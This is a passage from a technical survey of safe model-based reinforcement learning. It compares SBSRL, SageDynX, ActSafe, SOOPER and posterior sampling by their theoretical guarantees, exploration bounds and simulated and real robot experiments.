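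When no safe policy reaches the threshold, the agent has learned enough about all the safe policies, so it drops the exploration constraint and returns the policy with the highest reward. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar constraint in an MPC scheme that does not need resets.

The second theorem bounds how long this takes. Suppose the agent is still exploring after $E$ episodes. It has collected at least $\kappa$ of predicted uncertainty in each, so at least $E\kappa$ in total. As in the regret proofs for GPs, the uncertainty an agent can meet in $E$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{E\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the largest possible information gain. The agent predicts its uncertainty with the mean model but meets it in the real system, and correcting for this costs a factor of $\beta$, the multiplier of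 the confidence set. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward, the theory sets $\kappa$ proportional to $\epsilon/\beta$. Leaving out constants, this gives

$$E\,\frac{\epsilon}{\beta}\le\beta\sqrt{E\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E\le\frac{\beta^4\gamma}{\epsilon^2}\approx\frac{\gamma^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

because $\beta^2$ grows like $\gamma$. Halving the acceptable loss roughly quadruples the number of episodes. The bound is finite only if $\gamma^3$ grows more slowly than the number of observations. For a Matérn kernel with four state variables and inputs in total, this requires $\nu>4$, which rules out the rougher kernels that engineers often choose.

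The final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that the agent could reach safely. If a walking robot is safe at slow and fast speeds but falls at every speed in between, an agent that starts slowly may never find the fast gait. The comparison also leaves out policies that come too close to the budget.

### Pendulums, networks and a race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with GP models on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The budgets limited the pendulum's angular speed and the cart's distance from the centre. With 30 sampled models, SBSRL kept within the budget in every episode of all five runs and came close to the best possible reward. An agent that applied the constraint only to the mean model violated it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe, which spent their first three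 or five episodes exploring without regard to reward.

These experiments differ from the theory. The agent searched over action sequences with a version of the cross-entropy method, penalised violations instead of excluding them, and used a fixed exploration threshold chosen by hand. For the main results, it also sampled each step's prediction independently, which the theorems don't cover. Vignola and colleagues compared this shortcut with two ways of sampling whole functions.

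| How the agent drew its models | Final reward, pendulum | Final reward, cart-pole | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once from the prior, then clipped | −190.3 | −274.8 | none |
| From the posterior before each episode, then clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | small, on cart-pole |
| Independently at each step | −185.5 | −274.8 | none |

On cart-pole, the average violation was at most 0.025, against a budget of 1.5. Independent draws did at least as well as consistent functions there, so the advantage that consistent functions had in the MPC simulations doesn't appear in every task.

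For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues replace the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks and train a policy network together with an estimate of its cost under each ensemble member. They present this version as a heuristic, and nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the true system. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five starting policies on recorded data and ran five online experiments from each. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout and earned more reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. On cart-pole, larger ensembles stayed further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

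The last test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal, receiving a new command 60 times per second. The car has seven state variables and two inputs, but its sensors and motors react with a delay, so the networks also received past measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL started from 25,000 recorded steps (about seven minutes of driving) of a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes. In three runs, it improved on the starting policy's reward and kept the average cost within the budget. When the constraint applied to the average of the five cost estimates instead, the same agent had higher costs during training.

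## Safe learning of the dynamics without resets

SBSRL limits only the expected cost, and it learns in episodes, so someone has to put the race car back at the start after every run. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues do without resets and require the state and input constraints to hold at every step of a single continuous run. Their agent plans with a set of plausible models rather than one drawn at random. Each plan must be safe under every model in the set (pessimism) and lead somewhere informative under at least one (optimism).

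### Safe under every model, informative under one

The agent keeps a set $\mathcal F$ of plausible models, which contains the functions that lie inside every GP confidence band computed so far. New data can only remove models from this set. Let $b(x,u)$ be the width of the current band at state $x$ and action $u$. The planner looks for a policy such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F:\quad & x_k\in\mathcal X,\quad u_k\in\mathcal U,\quad x_H\in\mathcal S,\\
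\text{for some } f\in\mathcal F:\quad & b(x_k,u_k)\ge\epsilon_d\ \text{ at some step } k .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is a terminal safe set, and the first line must also hold for all noise within a known bound. The agent carries out the plan, updates the model with the new measurements and plans again. Exploration ends when no policy meets both conditions.

Suppose a drone hovers at one end of a hall, and the crosswind further along is unknown. Its plan must keep it off the walls under every plausible model of the wind, and must end in a stable hover. But the plan only has to reach the 6-metre mark, where the wind is very uncertain, in one of those models. Requiring the plan to reach it in every model could leave a very uncertain agent without any plan, just when it most needs data. Prajapat and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier scheme.

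The real drone may never reach the 6-metre mark, because the wind along the way is unknown. If it does, it measures the wind there. If it drifts off course after 3 metres, the wind at that point differed from what the plan assumed, and the drone has just measured it. The regret proof for PSRL relies on a similar division into two cases.

To make this precise, suppose the band was narrower than some $\epsilon_c$ everywhere the real system went. Then the model was nearly right along the real path, so the planned path can't have strayed far from it. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which nearby states can move apart per step, $L_b$ the limit on how fast the band's width changes with the state, and $\bar w$ the noise bound. The two paths differ after $k$ steps by less than

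$$(\epsilon_c+\bar w)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(L+L_b)^j .$$

The band at the planned destination can be wider than at the corresponding real state by at most $L_b$ times this distance. The planner therefore uses the threshold

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_b\,(\epsilon_c+\bar w)\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}(L+L_b)^j .$$

A destination that meets this threshold contradicts the assumption that the bands along the real path were all narrow, so at least one real measurement came from a place where the band was at least $\epsilon_c$ wide.

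The threshold can be far above $\epsilon_c$. With $L=1$, $L_b=0.1$, $\epsilon_c=0.01$ and no noise, it is 0.026 for a 10-step plan and 0.19 for a 31-step plan. With $L=1.2$ and 31 steps it is over 11, so the agent would stop exploring while its model was still useless.

### When exploration ends

Each plan yields at least one measurement with a band width of $\epsilon_c$ or more. As in the regret proofs for GPs, the squared widths over all measurements add up to at most a multiple of $\beta^2\gamma$, where $\beta$ is the multiplier of the confidence band and $\gamma$ the largest possible information gain. The number $n$ of plans is therefore limited:

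$$n\,\epsilon_c^2\le C\beta^2\gamma,\qquad C=\frac{8H}{\ln(1+H/\sigma^2)} .$$

Since $\beta^2$ grows like $\gamma$, the limit is finite if $\gamma^2$ grows more slowly than the number of measurements. For a Matérn kernel with a total of four state variables and inputs, this requires $\nu>2$, whereas SBSRL requires $\nu>4$. The limit is still very large, at about 19 million plans for $H=31$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\gamma=50$, $\beta=11$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$.

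When exploration ends, the agent can plan safely with nearly every policy that is safe in the real system with a margin of $\epsilon$. The designer can make $\epsilon$ as small as desired if there is no noise, but noise sets a minimum. One of the paper's simulations uses a pendulum with a noise bound of 0.001 and plans of 31 steps. If $L=1$ and $L_b=0.1$, the paper's formulas give a minimum $\epsilon$ of about 14, which is more than the pendulum's whole permitted range of 3.3 radians. If feedback reduces $L$ to 0.8, the minimum falls to about 0.06.

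Kakade and colleagues avoided this exponential growth in their regret bound for LC³. Prajapat and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumptions of the LC³ analysis, which are Gaussian noise and a limit on how large the costs can get. For linear systems with quadratic cost, a stabilising policy is enough to meet that limit. With such a policy, $L$ is below 1 in a suitable measure of distance, and the safe agent's bound also no longer grows exponentially.

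### Able to return without returning

The basic scheme explores everything it safely can, whether or not the task requires it, and each plan ends with the system back in the safe set. A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as the task requires. Before each plan, it computes two values:

- the highest reward in any plausible model, over all policies that are safe in that model with a margin of $\epsilon$;
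- the highest reward it can be sure of with a policy that is safe in every model, after subtracting an allowance for model error.

If the first value is 100 and the second 70, further learning might gain up to 30. If the values later reach 92 and 88 and the designer accepts a loss of up to 5, the agent stops exploring. It may still know little about parts of the system that the task doesn't involve.

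Until then, the agent looks for a plan that is safe in every model, informative in one, and useful for the task, for example by staying near the most promising path. It follows this plan only until it has collected an informative measurement, then updates the model and plans again from wherever it is. The rest of the old plan, followed by the backup controller, is still safe because the update has only removed models. The agent therefore always has a way back to the safe set, but it returns only when exploration is over or when it finds nothing informative within reach, which Prajapat and colleagues say typically doesn't happen in practice.

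With probability at least $1-\delta$, SageDynX provably satisfies its constraints at all times, stops exploring after a finite number of updates, and ends with a policy whose reward is within a multiple of $\epsilon$ of the best. Unlike the safety guarantee, the reward guarantee covers only a finite horizon.

### What the assumptions exclude

The designer must know the bound $B$ on the norm of the dynamics and a bound on the noise. The system must start in a safe set where the backup controller works for every plausible model. The agent must also be able to steer any of these models from any state in the set to any other within a fixed time, so that it can reach the best starting point for its task. SageDynX also assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within $\epsilon_c$.

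The "best policy" in the theorem is the best one reachable from the initially safe policies along a continuous path of policies, each safe with margin $\epsilon$. The walking robot that falls at medium speeds can't reach its fast gait this way. It may still discover the fast gait if data from slow walking reduce the model's uncertainty enough at high speeds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A posterior-sampling agent might try the fast gait much sooner, but it might also try a medium speed and fall.

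### How much data any agent needs

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm needs for a near-optimal policy. They consider a system whose next state depends only on the action, $x_1=f(u)+\text{noise}$, with the next state as the reward. Finding the best action then means finding the peak of an unknown function from noisy measurements, and earlier work had already established how hard that is. Leaving out constants, the number of measurements is at least

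$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{squared exponential kernel:}\quad & \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac B\epsilon\Big)^{d/2},\\
\text{Matérn kernel:}\quad & \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac B\epsilon\Big)^{d/\nu}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first factor is roughly the number of measurements needed to detect a bump of height $\epsilon$ at one place despite the noise. The second reflects the number of places where such a bump could be. In the theorem, $d$ is the number of state variables, although the unknown function in the proof's example depends only on the action.

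For the squared exponential kernel, SageDynX's upper bound has the same factor $1/\epsilon^2$ as the lower bound, but the logarithm is raised to the power $2d$ instead of $d/2$. Prajapat and colleagues describe this as a match up to logarithmic factors. With $d=4$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the lower bound by 12 and the upper bound by about 260,000. So it is unclear how close the algorithm is to the best possible one, especially for rougher functions.

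### A drone and a racing car

The two main experiments were simulations, each run with ten random seeds. A drone with six state variables and two propellers had to follow a heart-shaped path in an unknown wind, and a car with four state variables had to follow an oval track between two boundaries. Both planned 31 steps ahead with 15 sampled models and stayed within their limits in every run.

The experiments measured regret as the accumulated distance from an agent that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either comparison agent. One comparison agent never updated its model. The other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task, so it was bound to do badly at the start. Neither used posterior sampling, so the experiments don't show how much reward SageDynX gave up by staying safe.

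Computing a plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7, and the car needed a new input every 60 milliseconds. The implementation saved time by departing from the theory:

- It enforced the constraints on the sampled models without the extra margin that a finite number of samples requires.
- Prajapat and colleagues chose the number of samples by checking how well they covered the possible paths.
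- The planner optimised a fixed sequence of actions instead of a feedback policy.

The agents also began with some data. The drone's data came from a grid over its whole permitted range, including high speeds and steep angles. An engineer might not be able to collect such data safely on a real drone before learning starts.

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) combines pessimistic, optimistic and exploration problems in a similar way, but for a different type of model. It also proves that exploration ends in finite time.

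### ActSafe explores first

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) had already combined pessimism and optimism for agents that learn in episodes with a cost budget. It first explores for a fixed number of episodes, choosing the policy with the highest expected uncertainty among those known to be safe, and then pursues reward.

It starts with at least one safe policy and adds others that are similar enough. Suppose the budget is 10 and a known policy costs at most 7 in any plausible model. A policy whose cost can differ from this by at most 2 is also safe, because it costs at most 9. A policy whose cost can differ by 4 might cost 11, so the agent cannot add it yet. If more data lower the known policy's worst-case cost to 5.5, the agent can add that policy too, because it then costs at most 9.5.

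Yarden As and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling and optimism about reward don't deliberately expand the safe set. Suppose a delivery robot knows two safe routes. Route A earns 10, and route B earns 8 but crosses a surface with unknown grip. Route C crosses the same surface and earns 15, but the robot can't yet rule out an accident there. An agent that seeks reward among the safe routes always takes A, because B can't earn more. It therefore never learns about the grip and can't add C to its safe routes. ActSafe tries B because the grip is uncertain. SageDynX would keep exploring because C is safe in some plausible model, so the optimistic value stays at 15 while the agent can be sure of only 10.

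ActSafe's theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is nearly the best one within reach. The bound on the length of the exploration stage grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 64.

In tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole with GP models, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. Two other agents, one that ignored model uncertainty in its safety checks and one with no safety constraint, did incur costs but ended with higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of initial data collection without a safety requirement. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the other agents, but still did so sometimes. The image results therefore support using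 ActSafe after data has been collected in a controlled setting, but they don't show that it is safe from the first step.

### Limiting the loss during learning

ActSafe guarantees the reward of only its final policy, so its performance during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl and colleagues bound the total regret over all episodes while keeping every episode safe with high probability. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a cautious policy to fall back on, which could come from a simulator or recorded data.

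Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost it would still incur if it took the action and then followed the cautious policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far exceeds the budget, it follows the cautious policy instead. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, it may take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7. SOOPER computes the estimate using the mean model with an added cost for uncertainty, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model.

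The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn, so it learns to avoid the handover if it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore at the same time, so it needs no separate exploration stage.

Over $N$ episodes, the regret bound is of order $\gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, which grows more slowly than $N$ for the squared exponential kernel. For a Matérn kernel with four state variables and inputs in total, the bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\nu>12$, which excludes all the Matérn kernels that engineers commonly use. The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's cost is no higher than the best policy's.

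In simulations, SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from those its cautious policy had trained on. On a real race car that received 60 commands per second, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward across five runs and stayed within the budget throughout. These agents used ensembles of neural networks, so the evidence for their safety is empirical. The car returned to a starting position after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem for their approach.

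### The price compared with posterior sampling

The earlier system $x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta u_t+w_t$, with its target of 1 and limit of 1.5, illustrates the drawback of pessimism. PSRL had about a 26% chance of breaking the limit in its first episode. Suppose a pessimistic agent with the same prior allows for every $\theta$ between 0 and 2 and, for simplicity, ignores the noise. Starting from 0, it may apply at most $u=0.75$.

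If the true $\theta$ is 0.8, the state lands near 0.6. This adds 0.16 to the expected cost, four times as much as the action $u=1$ would. After one typical measurement, the agent can raise the action to about 1.14, and after another it can aim at the target. In this case, caution delays the agent by only a couple of episodes. The delay is longer if there are many unknowns, or if the agent must learn about one region before it can safely enter the next.

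One could instead keep posterior sampling and add safety afterwards. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) describes an agent that uses model predictive path integral control to plan with a sampled model, then solves a separate problem to obtain a safe action. Its model is linear in the action, which makes that problem easy to solve. Filtering actions this way is simpler than planning for safety and information together, but As and colleagues warn that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. In the delivery example, the robot might plan to take route C under a sampled model and the filter might divert it to A every time, so it would never test the surface.

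PSRL needs neither an initial safe set nor a backup controller, and its regret bound compares it with the best policy, even if the agent could reach that policy only by trying unsafe ones. That bound is an average over a prior, whereas the pessimistic guarantee covers any system whose norm is below $B$. Choosing a large $B$ as a precaution widens the confidence band, and the agent may then find no informative plan that is safe in every plausible model. If $B$ is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the band, and a plan that is safe in every plausible model can still crash the real system.
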